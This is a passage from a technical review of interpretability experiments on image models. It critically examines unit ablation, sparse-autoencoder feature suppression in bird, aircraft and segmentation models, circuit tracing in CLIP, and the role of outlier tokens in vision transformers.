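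They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average across classes, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Whether a property of a unit predicted the damage depended on which damage they looked at:

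| Property of the unit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Higher selectivity, slightly less damage | Higher selectivity, more damage |
| Correlation with a class's predicted probability | Higher correlation, slightly less damage | Higher correlation, more damage |
| Overlap with a visual concept | Higher overlap, slightly less damage | Higher overlap, more damage, but a weaker link |
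| Total size of the weights | Larger weights, more damage | Larger weights, more damage |

Given only how much a unit overlapped with each visual concept, a simple classifier correctly predicted which class the unit's removal would hurt most for 38.7% of units. A random guess among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. The classifier was fitted to three copies of AlexNet and tested on two others.

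How much a single unit matters also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, silencing a random half of the layer's channels at each training step, removing any one unit afterwards did much less damage to its worst-hit class because the information had spread across the layer. Single units in the layer below compensated by becoming more important.

### Why both results can be true

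If every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for the $K$ classes:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

With 365 classes, the 23-point drop on "youth hostel" adds only 0.06 points to the overall drop. Even a unit whose removal took one class from 100% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. A unit that is active for a single class can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy, however much that class depends on it. Morcos and colleagues measured an average over all classes, while Zhou and colleagues looked at each class separately. The 2018 reply confirmed the original finding about overall performance.

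This arithmetic explains less about the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Each has ten classes, so losing one class entirely could lower overall accuracy by 10 percentage points. Redundancy may be the better explanation for these networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, identify redundancy as a weakness of removing units one at a time.

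A hypothesis about a unit has to specify which output should change when the unit is removed, because "this unit matters" is too vague to test. For example, the prediction that removing a unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms without changing accuracy on waterfalls would be wrong if bedroom accuracy didn't fall or if waterfall accuracy changed.

### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined removal with a systematic way of naming units. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on Places, and concentrated on the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. (The paper applies the same approach to an image generator.)

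They named each unit after the concept it overlapped most, as in the original *Network Dissection*, but used a segmentation model instead of hand-labelled regions to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. To mark where a unit was active, they enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and selected the positions where the activation was in the unit's top 1% across all images. The overlap score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two marked areas over all the held-out images. The paper's summary leaves out matches below 4%.

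That cut-off is stricter than it sounds, because the 1% threshold limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 10% of the total area, a unit marked on 1% of the total area can score at most 10%, even if every marked position is correct. One unit scored only 9.0% for airplanes, yet a simple threshold on its activity separated airliners and warplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy (chance was 50%). The network had never been trained with an "airplane" label. The segmentation model's mistakes carry over into the units' names, and its mean IoU on objects was 23.4%.

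Bau and colleagues measured a unit's importance to a scene class by how much removing it reduced the network's ability to tell that class from all the others. They ranked the units on training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of them on validation images, so that units ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result. The four most important units for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

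| Units removed, out of 512 | "Ski resort" against all other classes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four units account for more than half of the network's advantage over chance on ski resorts, and twenty account for nearly all of it. The result was similar on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

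As a group, the 20 units nearly pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker because setting the other 492 units to zero gives the later layers activations that no photograph would produce, and because telling ski resorts from everything else is much easier than choosing among 365 scenes.

Bau and colleagues ranked the units by damage alone, without using their names, and the four they chose all matched things one would expect at a ski resort. That makes it more plausible that the network recognises ski resorts partly by their snow. But the experiment removed whole units, and a unit that matches snow may also respond to other things.

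### What removing units could not settle

When a unit responds to several concepts, removing it removes its response to all of them. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit in the ImageNet version of AlexNet that responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it hurt classification of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle" most. All three classes may depend on lettering, or the unit may respond to something different in each, and the damage would look the same in both cases.

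The opposite problem arises when several units respond to one concept. Bau and colleagues found more than one unit for "airplane" and more than one for "head", so removing one of these units doesn't remove the concept. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports both problems in a convolutional network and a vision transformer. One unit covered the tail and the paws of a squirrel, and several units could capture the same concept.

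Removal also tests only the network that training happened to produce. To test whether networks need class-selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that discouraged them. In a network trained on ImageNet-style photographs, test accuracy rose by more than 2%. In a CIFAR-10 network, they reduced class selectivity nearly to zero, and accuracy fell by about 2%. So a classifier can work well without such units, but one that has them may still use them. VGG-16 could perhaps have learned to recognise ski resorts without a snow unit, but the trained network got much worse at recognising them when its snow unit was removed.

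### Single units since 2025

Recent methods for naming units no longer limit each unit to one label. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, still match units to segmentation masks, but they search for logical combinations of concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", and use a segmentation model that accepts any concept a user types in. They also label weak and strong activations separately, whereas the top-1% rule leaves out weaker activations.

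Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure how mixed each channel of a ResNet-50 is by taking the 50 image patches that most strongly activated it and scoring how clearly they fell into distinct groups. Channels in the last block scored higher than those in the block before it. However, two of the score's three parts make it less reliable than it looks. One compares the grouping with that of randomly rotated data, but rotation leaves all the distances unchanged, so the comparison cannot separate real groups from chance. The other rewards groups that line up with class labels, so a channel that responds only to wheels might look mixed because it fires on both buses and bicycles.

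*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the units, based on the idea that if a unit fires on both dogs and violins, different units in the layer below probably drive it in each case. The method groups a unit's strongest activations by which lower units caused them, then divides its incoming weights among several subunits, one per group. The subunits add up exactly to the original unit, so the network behaves as before until someone edits one of them, and there is no reconstruction error to add back. In DINOv2, a score for how well each unit's top images fit together rose from 36.2 to 64.9, compared with 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder (SAE). But the method treats each unit separately, so the same concept can still appear in subunits of many units.

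Other studies remove whole units in groups. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raises or lowers the score of the top class on each image, and looks for sets of channels that contribute together. Removing the 2% of channels most involved in "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing channels by their contribution worked better than choosing them by their activity, which makes sense because a very active channel may have no effect on the output or may lower the class's score. In vision transformers, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing groups of linked neurons lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random neurons.

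Removing units can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy even if they don't represent anything visible, so a large drop doesn't show that a unit detects an important object. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found about ten neurons in a CLIP-style model that produce unusually large activations on a few background patches, where the model seems to store information about the whole image. Setting these neurons to zero cut ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Accuracy held up when they instead moved the large activations to an extra token outside the image, so the model relied on the activations but didn't need them to be on those patches.

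Researchers still disagree about how far single units can be trusted. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats the standard view that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues instead that most neurons are clean. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also give evidence in favor of single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. For image classifiers, the removal experiments suggest that single units are often more meaningful than random directions, but that a small group of units is usually a better guide to what a class depends on.

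## Does suppressing a named visual attribute change the predicted class?

Removing a unit shows which classes the model recognises less accurately without it, regardless of what the unit responds to. An SAE feature allows a more precise test, because researchers can first name the visual attribute and then predict the effect of suppressing it. If a classifier uses yellow to recognise a species of bird, suppressing "yellow feathers" should change the predicted species to a similar one that has no yellow.

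Two studies have tested this on a classifier, one with birds and one with aircraft. All the published bird edits changed the predicted class, but none of the aircraft edits did.

### Four bird edits

Stevens and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer. Their linear head for 200 bird species identified 79.9% of the validation photographs correctly. They trained the SAE on patch tokens from layer 11 of 12, using images from ImageNet, so its features were not fitted to the bird task.

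A user selects some patches in a photograph, such as the jay's wing, and the SAE lists the features that are most active there. The user names a feature from its example images, turns it down and checks the new label. Stevens and colleagues published four examples:

| Original label | Suppressed feature | New label | Main difference between the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker | The nutcracker has no blue plumage |
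| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird | The chest is gray instead of yellow |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler | Wilson's warbler has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow | The sparrow has similar wing bars but no red |

### Why the new label matters more than the flip

Almost any edit will change a label if it does enough damage, so a flip alone is weak evidence about blue or yellow. The new label is more informative. Suppose an edit subtracts an amount $a$ of a direction $d$ from the vector that enters a linear head. Class $c$ overtakes the original class $y$ when

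$$a > \frac{s_y - s_c}{(w_y - w_c)\cdot d}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. As $a$ grows, the label moves first to the class for which the right-hand side is smallest. This is a class that had a high score already, or one that depends on $d$ much less than the original class does. (In the bird experiment there is a transformer layer between the edit and the head, so the formula is only approximate.)

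The 200 species include the Florida jay, which is also blue. For example, the scores before the edit might be 10 for the blue jay, 9 for the Florida jay and 7.5 for Clark's nutcracker. If suppressing blue lowered both jays' scores by 4 and didn't change the nutcracker's, the scores would become 6, 5 and 7.5, and the predicted class would change to the nutcracker. If the feature instead detected blue jays as a species, suppressing it would lower only the blue jay's score, and the prediction would change to the Florida jay. The prediction actually changed to a bird without blue, which fits "blue feathers" better than "blue jay" as a description of the feature.

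The warbler edit is more convincing than the kingbird edit. The gray kingbird is the only other kingbird among the 200 species, so almost any moderate damage might have produced that label. The dataset has more than twenty warblers, many of them partly yellow, and the label moved to one that looks much like a Canada warbler without its necklace.

All four examples would be stronger evidence if the paper reported the second-ranked class before each edit and the effect of suppressing other active features by the same amount. It also doesn't report how often such edits leave the label unchanged. The abstract of a later version calls the edits "qualitative, falsifiable demonstrations", which seems right. The paper's conclusion that the features "capture genuine causal relationships" is too strong for four selected photographs. A proper test would be to suppress "yellow feathers" in every photograph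 of a tropical kingbird and count how many labels change to a species without yellow.

### Eight aircraft features

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) is a small study, but it did measure flip rates and include controls. It fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families, such as the Boeing 737. The network classified 92.2% of test images correctly. An SAE with 8,192 features then decomposed the network's last feature map, a 7 × 7 grid of vectors.

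The study used eight features, chosen by hand for variety. They responded mainly to landing gear, the fairings under the wings, cabin windows, the cockpits of old warplanes, the struts of biplanes, and areas around the wings and engines. Each responded to more than one part. For three of the features, the 50 patches with the strongest response all came from one aircraft family.

Each feature was tested in two ways on the 50 patches where it was strongest. The first test blurred either the patch itself or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it. The second suppressed the feature inside the network without changing the photograph. The results below are averages over the eight features.

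| Edit | Drop in the correct class's logit | Drop in margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 block around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at all 49 locations | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

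The blurring results show that the features identify parts of the picture that affect the classifier's predictions. But the random blocks could fall anywhere else in the photograph, including on sky, so some of the gap between 22.0% and 4.5% may only reflect that the aircraft affects predictions more than the background does. Blurring random parts of the aircraft would have been a better control. Individual features also varied widely around the average. Blurring the larger block changed 54% of labels for the fairings feature and 4% for the feature that responded to the landing gear of the Boeing 737.

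Blurring the larger block lowered the correct class's logit about 46 times as much as removing the feature completely did in the suppression test. Blurring a patch also weakens the feature, but this is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Most of it must come from losing other information in those patches, or from the blur making the picture look unnatural.

Suppressing the feature for airliner windows lowered the correct class's logit by 0.074 but its margin by only 0.016, so the logit of the strongest competing class fell almost as much. This small change in margin is what one would expect if windows help the network recognise airliners in general but do little to tell one airliner from another. Suppressing a feature specific to the Boeing 747 had the largest effect, lowering the margin by 0.352.

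### Why the birds changed and the aircraft did not

The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict.

| | Bird edits | Aircraft edits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | CLIP vision transformer, with a linear head trained on birds | Convolutional network, trained further on aircraft |
| Classes and accuracy | 200 species, 79.9% | 70 families, 92.2% |
| Computation after the edit | One transformer layer and a linear head | Averaging over 49 locations and a classifier |
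| SAE | 24,576 features, trained on ImageNet | 8,192 features, trained on aircraft images |
| Edit | Feature turned down, final strength not given | Feature set to zero |
| Examples | Four chosen photographs | 50 strongest patches for each of eight features |
| Control edits | None | Random features |
| Labels changed | All four | None of 400 |

The simplest explanation is that the two studies selected their examples differently. Stevens and colleagues were illustrating what their method can do, so they had good reason to publish edits that worked. The aircraft study picked features that looked interpretable and covered a range of parts, without first checking whether they affected the label. A fair comparison would require choosing features the same way for both models.

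The original margin probably also affects whether a label changes. Blurring the larger block lowered the margin by 4.9 on average but left 78% of the aircraft labels unchanged, so many of those photographs must have started with very wide margins. They may have been unusually clear pictures, because the study tested each feature on the patches where it was strongest. The bird classifier made more mistakes and had to separate closely related species, so smaller edits could plausibly change its labels.

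The attributes also differ in size. Blue plumage can cover most of a bird, while biplane struts or landing gear may occupy one or two of the 49 locations. Averaging over all 49 dilutes a small part much more than a widespread colour.

The aircraft paper favours another explanation, that the evidence for a class is spread over many features. If effects added up, suppressing about 43 features with average effects would lower the margin as much as blurring the larger block did. This would fit the unit-removal results, where removing a group of units did far more damage to a class than removing one. The SAE may have contributed to the spreading. It left only about 0.2% of the variance unexplained on test images, far less than Li's SAEs, and it may have reached that accuracy by using many features for each image, so that each carried only a little of the evidence. The study didn't suppress groups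 of features, so it couldn't test either idea.

Backup mechanisms are a less likely explanation because only averaging and the final classifier follow the edit in the aircraft network, which leaves almost nothing that could compensate for it.

Selection and margins alone could explain why the two studies' results differ, so the difference doesn't show that CLIP relies on visible attributes and ConvNeXt does not.

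### Suppressing a class's strongest feature

Other edits have large effects on a whole test set. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as "church", "golf ball" and "petrol pump". Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the input vector to the network's final layer and looked for the feature with the largest average strength, positive or negative, on each class. For most classes, a single feature stood out.

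Flovik then edited the weights of the final layer instead of the activations, which makes the change permanent. To suppress a feature, the method changes the weight $w_{ij}$ between coordinate $j$ of the vector and class $i$ to

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the feature's decoder direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus enhances the feature.

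Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. The result was similar with ten differently initialised autoencoders and in a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the effect on other classes was larger but still limited. The network had labelled a picture containing both a church and a golf ball "church". The label changed to "golf ball" when Flovik either suppressed the "church" feature or enhanced the "golf ball" feature.

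These effects are much larger than those in the aircraft study, but the edit is also much less selective. In the earlier worked example, the activation vector is (3, 4, 1), the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and class A has weights (1, 1, 0). Setting the feature's strength to zero lowers A's score from 7 to 4.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight edit changes A's weights to (0.4, 0.2, 0) and its score to 2. Once $\alpha$ reaches about 1.67, both weights are zero, so A's score no longer depends on the first two coordinates, including anything other features contribute to them. A strong weight edit is therefore closer to removing a group of units than to suppressing one SAE feature.

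Flovik uses this kind of calculation to measure how much a class depends on its strongest feature. The critical threshold $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the class's score, leaving out its constant term, reaches zero. A linear approximation gives

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is entry $j$ of the activation vector. In the example this is 7/5 = 1.4, a little below the exact value of 1.67. But class B has a score of 5, and the label changes to B as soon as A falls below that, at $\alpha = 0.4$. A class can lose its label long before it loses all its evidence. In ResNet-18, $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$ was close to the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. The gap was wider in the vision transformer, perhaps because its scores are less decisive.

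A more basic problem with using the "church" result as evidence about an attribute is that Flovik selected the feature because it was strongest on churches, so it may be little more than the network's own "church" signal. If so, we would expect suppressing it to remove the label, and the result doesn't show whether the network had recognised a steeple, a window or a graveyard. Two other methods, ordinary steering with the same features and a weight edit based on a single example image, had nearly the same effect on the class.

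A "tower" feature makes a better test because it was often active on both churches and petrol pumps, some of which are tall and narrow. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches. Enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that churches have other recognisable features, such as stained glass, that the model can use instead. The example images alone would not have shown which class's predictions depended on the feature.

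### Disrupting many features at once

If the evidence for a class is spread across many features, editing related features together should have a larger effect. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, using CLIP and simple icons that stand for abstract ideas. They hypothesized that the model reaches a label such as "angry" through concrete things in the picture, such as fire or a face.

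Ding and colleagues decomposed the model with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. A transcoder is trained to approximate the output of the small network that processes each token within a layer. It takes the same input as that network and builds its output from a large dictionary of features. Here, each layer's dictionary had 49,152 features, of which up to 1,024 could be active on one token. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's small networks with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

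They then traced each prediction back to the image. They measured a feature's influence on a later feature by multiplying the first feature's strength by the rate at which the later one changes with it. They divided the credit for the "angry" score among the features that raised it, then among the features that raised those, and so on. The features that received credit form the circuit for that picture. Circuits had an average of 162 features out of 589,824.

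To test the circuits, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the contributions of features on the most important paths. As a control, they added the same kind of noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit. At the highest noise level, disrupting the circuit raised the negative log-probability of the correct label by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit they disrupted. An increase of this size divides the label's probability by about 4 to 30. The control never raised the negative log-probability by more than 0.0058, which lowers the label's probability by less than 1%.

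The control used the same number of randomly chosen features as the circuit but did not match their strength. About 95% of features are inactive on any one picture, so most of the random ones were probably inactive too. Every feature in a circuit has to be active, because a feature with zero strength receives no credit. Equally active random features would have been a harder comparison.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. Ding and colleagues kept the circuit, disrupted everything else, and then restored outside features in order of activity. The circuit alone did no better than a random one of the same size. Restoring 3% of the outside features brought the target score back to about 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it back to 98%. When they kept a random circuit instead, the score stayed low however many outside features they restored. Highly active features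 therefore could not replace the circuit, which was necessary but not sufficient for recovering the score.

If the extra 4% is a share of all features outside the circuit, it would include most of the roughly 5% that are active on a given picture. The model would then need both its circuit and a large part of everything else that is active.

The noise experiment also disrupts colours, shapes and objects together, so it doesn't show that "angry" depends on fire in particular. Human raters judged that 74.6% of the links between a feature's label and the abstract idea reflected a specific relation, compared with 22.9% when the idea was swapped for another. These ratings support the features' labels and give some support to the idea that "angry" depends on fire, but testing that would require suppressing the fire features while leaving the face alone.

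### Suppressing the influence of written words

A common CLIP failure provides a clearer test of a named attribute. If someone adds the word "orange" to a photograph in large letters, CLIP labels the photograph "orange" more than half the time, whatever it shows. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues looked for the connections inside the model that cause this error in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026).

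They ran each photograph with and without the added text. Then they went through the connections between the model's parts one at a time, replacing each connection's signal from the run with text by its signal from the run without. They dropped the connection if this barely changed the score for the written word. The remaining connections formed a circuit for the effect of text. They built such circuits for 13 words.

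To suppress the effect, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without text for each part of the circuit and each patch. This gives a direction $v$ for "text". They then edited each activation vector $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Because of the ReLU, the edit removes the text direction only where it is present and leaves vectors that point the other way unchanged. The two versions of each photograph differ only in the added text, so naming this direction takes much less guesswork than naming an SAE feature.

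| Added text | Labelled as the written word | Correct label, text present | Correct label, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The drop in the column for the written word is large partly because Żukowska and colleagues report results at the edit strength that reduces the error by 90%. The other two columns are more informative. Many labels returned to the object in the photograph, as expected if the edit removed the text's influence. For large and small words, accuracy on photographs without text fell by less than two points. The bird edits lack this kind of measurement of the direction of the change over many images.

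The controls are also better. When Żukowska and colleagues applied the same procedure to the same number of random connections, accuracy fell about as much, but the text kept much more of its influence. With random connections from outside the circuit, the text's influence fell only when accuracy was collapsing, and some strong edits increased that influence.

Editing random connections worked better in another test, in which the model had to match pictures with captions, some of them altered to mention weapons or other dangers. The unedited model wrongly retrieved altered captions for 11.68% of pictures. Editing circuits for three kinds of gun reduced this to between 4.86% and 5.69%, while editing random connections reduced it to about 9%, or around 40% of the improvement. Without the random comparison, the circuits would have looked more specific than they were.

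These results show that CLIP relies on written words when they are prominent in the picture. Removing this pathway does little harm on ordinary photographs, at least for the circuits found with large or small text, which suggests that CLIP seldom needs it for them. How much a model relies on a feature can therefore depend on the pictures used to test it.

A model may have more than one circuit that leads to the same label. Żukowska and colleagues also searched for the connections a model uses to recognize ordinary classes, such as dog breeds, and repeated the search with different photographs of the same class. Two circuits for one class typically shared 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either. The researchers interpret the differences as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping sets of connections can each recognize the class.

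### Adding a feature to neutral pictures

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) test sufficiency instead. They take 32 neutral pictures on which a feature is inactive and add the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. The feature's label is the most common label among the images that activate it most, and the feature passes only if all 32 pictures change to that label.

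If a feature changed each picture's label independently with a probability of 90%, it would pass only about 3% of the time, since $0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$. But the criterion is lenient about the size of the edit, because Suresh and colleagues search over a range of strengths for one that works. With a linear head, adding an amount $\alpha$ of direction $d$ changes the score of class $k$ by $\alpha\,(w_k\cdot d)$. When $\alpha$ is large enough, these changes outweigh the original differences in score, and the class with the largest $w_k \cdot d$ wins on every picture. Even a random direction would then give all 32 pictures the same label, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The more important result is that the shared label matches the one predicted from the example images, which a random direction would rarely achieve.

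Suresh and colleagues applied the criterion to features from SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for 1.3 million images of pure random noise. They then looked for the natural photographs that activated each feature most. Many features responded to a consistent kind of object, and some passed the 32-picture test, mostly in the early and middle layers. This is good evidence that the features that passed are sufficient to make CLIP produce the expected label, but not that CLIP relies on them.

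The test can also reject features that a classifier relies on. Adding "red feathers" to a picture of an empty road may not change the prediction to purple finch, because red is only part of what distinguishes the bird. A feature that corresponds to a whole class is much more likely to pass than one for a colour or a body part.

Some researchers steer models to make them more accurate, as *Beyond Interpretability* did with CLIP. If amplifying a feature improves accuracy, that may suggest the unedited model made little use of the feature, so the improvement isn't good evidence that the model relied on it. Suppose a model makes so little use of stripes that they add only 0.1 to its score for "zebra", and a blurry zebra loses to "horse" by 1. Multiplying the strength of the stripes by 20 raises their contribution to 2, which is enough to correct the label.

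An edit can improve performance without targeting the right part of the model. In the caption-matching test, Żukowska and colleagues found that a mild edit to the "rifle" circuit raised the share of pictures whose top-ranked caption was correct from 40.42% to 44.33%. The same edit to random connections produced more than half of that gain, raising the share to 42.51%.

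## Does editing a feature change only the matching part of a segmentation map or a description?

A classifier gives one label for a whole picture. If suppressing "blue feathers" changes the label from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, the new label doesn't show whether the edit also disturbed the model's representation of the beak, the branch or the sky. A segmentation map labels every patch, and a description usually mentions several things, so with either one we can also check the parts that shouldn't change. If a feature represents sand, suppressing it should remove the label from the sandy patches and leave the labels for the water and the people unchanged. Keeping the other labels is harder, because almost any edit that does enough damage will remove the sand label.

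### Suppressing sand

Stevens and colleagues, who also made the bird edits, tried this with DINOv2 and a linear head trained on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs with labelled regions. They considered its mIoU of 35.1% good enough for studying edits. They selected the sandy patches of a photograph, and the SAE listed the features most active there, including one whose example images showed sand. They then suppressed that feature in every patch. The paper has four more examples of the same kind:

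| Suppressed feature | Where the feature was active | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sand | Sand becomes "earth, ground" and "water" | Little change |
| Painting | The framed painting disappears from the map | Little change |
| Toilet | The toilet disappears from the map | Little change |
| Bed | Pillows become "pillow", the bedspread becomes "table" | Not described |
| Car | All the cars disappear | A van disappears too |

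The new labels for the sand are weak evidence by themselves, because "earth" was probably the runner-up. The bed example is more informative because one edit produced two different labels. If the edit had pushed every patch towards a default class, the pillows and the bedspread would have got the same label. Instead, each patch got a label that fits what was left in it, although "table" is a mistake.

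The change to the van could be a side effect of the edit. Or the feature could represent road vehicles in general, in which case the edit was selective and the name "car" was too narrow. Checking how strong the feature was on the van before the edit would help show which explanation is right.

### How much of the selectivity is automatic?

Stevens and colleagues stress that the other regions stayed the same even though they edited every patch. How much this shows depends on the strength they set for the feature. If they set it to zero and "sand" was already inactive on the sky, the edit doesn't touch the sky patches, and their labels can change only through attention in the one remaining transformer layer. An unchanged sky then mostly confirms that the feature is inactive there, which is useful to know but is more about the SAE than about how the model uses sand.

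The result would be more informative if the edit had set the feature to a fixed negative value. OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, the documentation for the team's code, describes an experiment that sets a feature to −2 times its highest observed strength. If that maximum were 5, the new value would be −10, so a sandy patch with strength 4 would change by 14 and a sky patch with strength 0 would still change by 10. If the sky kept its label, that would be good evidence of selectivity, although the SAE's encoder could never produce such negative activations. The caption of the sand example mentions only suppression, so it is unclear which kind of edit made the picture.

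The paper generalizes from these examples, describing the SAE's features as "pseudo-orthogonal", meaning that their directions are not exactly perpendicular but the features are functionally independent in practice. The directions can't all be perpendicular, because the SAE has 24,576 features in a space of 768 dimensions. The features can still be functionally independent, because the effect of an edit on a linear head's class scores depends on how the edited direction overlaps with the class weights, regardless of how it overlaps with other features. For example, editing the sand direction could leave every score except "sand" nearly unchanged even if that direction overlaps with many other features.

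But independence in this sense is specific to a particular head, and a depth head on the same activations might respond to the same edit quite differently. Five photographs are also far too few to support a claim about thousands of features, especially since the researchers picked them as illustrations. And a map of labels doesn't show damage that is too small to change a label. A map of the change in margin at each patch would show this damage and take no extra work.

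The code documentation does define a way to measure selectivity. For a class $c$, it counts the patches that the head originally labelled $c$ and the patches that it labelled something else:

$$\text{target change rate} = \frac{\text{patches of class } c \text{ that changed label}}{\text{all patches originally labelled } c}$$

$$\text{other change rate} = \frac{\text{other patches that changed label}}{\text{all other patches}}$$

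A selective edit has a high target rate and a low other rate. The plan compares hand-picked and automatically selected features with the right controls, random SAE features and random directions. However, the documentation gives no results, and the paper's only evidence is its example pictures.

Even with results, the other change rate would need careful interpretation, because the plan pools patches from the entire validation set. Suppose a class appears in one image out of 50, and suppressing its feature changes 20% of the surrounding patches in those images. If the other images don't change, the pooled rate is only about 0.4%. Reporting images that contain the class separately would be better.

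### Units that create outlier tokens

There is little quantitative evidence on segmentation and depth. Some of the best figures come from Jiang and colleagues, who edited the units that produce unusually large activations on a few background patches. The tokens for these patches, called outlier tokens, lose most of the information about their own patch but still represent the whole image. A linear classifier given a single outlier token from DINOv2 identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the [CLS] token.

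To find the responsible units, they marked the positions of the outliers in many images and looked in the preceding layers for the units with the highest average activity at those positions. They then moved outliers by copying each unit's highest activation to the chosen patches and setting the unit to zero everywhere else. The outliers appeared at the chosen patches, even when these formed the shape of a heart, while the same edit to random units had little effect. This well-controlled experiment shows that a few units determine where the outliers appear in the model.

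They then moved the outliers to an extra token outside the image and measured three tasks:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation mIoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unedited | 86.3% | 48.2% | 0.387 |
| DINOv2, outliers moved | 86.3% | 49.1% | 0.378 |
| DINOv2, trained with extra tokens | 86.7% | 49.1% | 0.382 |
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 77.4% | 40.2% | 0.603 |
| OpenCLIP, outliers moved | 77.5% | 40.3% | 0.595 |

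This pattern is what we would expect if outliers damage local information. Classification can use whole-image information wherever it is stored, so it hardly changes. Segmentation and depth estimation depend on information about each patch, and they improve slightly. But segmentation improves by less than one point for DINOv2 and barely at all for OpenCLIP, and averages over whole maps can't show whether the improvement was in the patches that used to hold outliers. The scores also come from linear probing, which trains a head on each model's activations, so the head could adapt to the edit. Stevens and colleagues kept their head fixed, which is a cleaner test of what an existing head uses.

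Because of the outliers, the effects of an edit may not stay local. If a patch of empty wall holds information about the whole scene, editing that patch can affect objects on the other side of the picture.

### Which features each task uses

A head's weights can show which features could affect its output, without any edit. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, allowing about eight to be active on each token, and asked which of them matter for classification, segmentation and depth. If a linear head reads the activations directly, the score of output $k$ is roughly a sum over features,

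$$s_k \approx \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot w_k)$$

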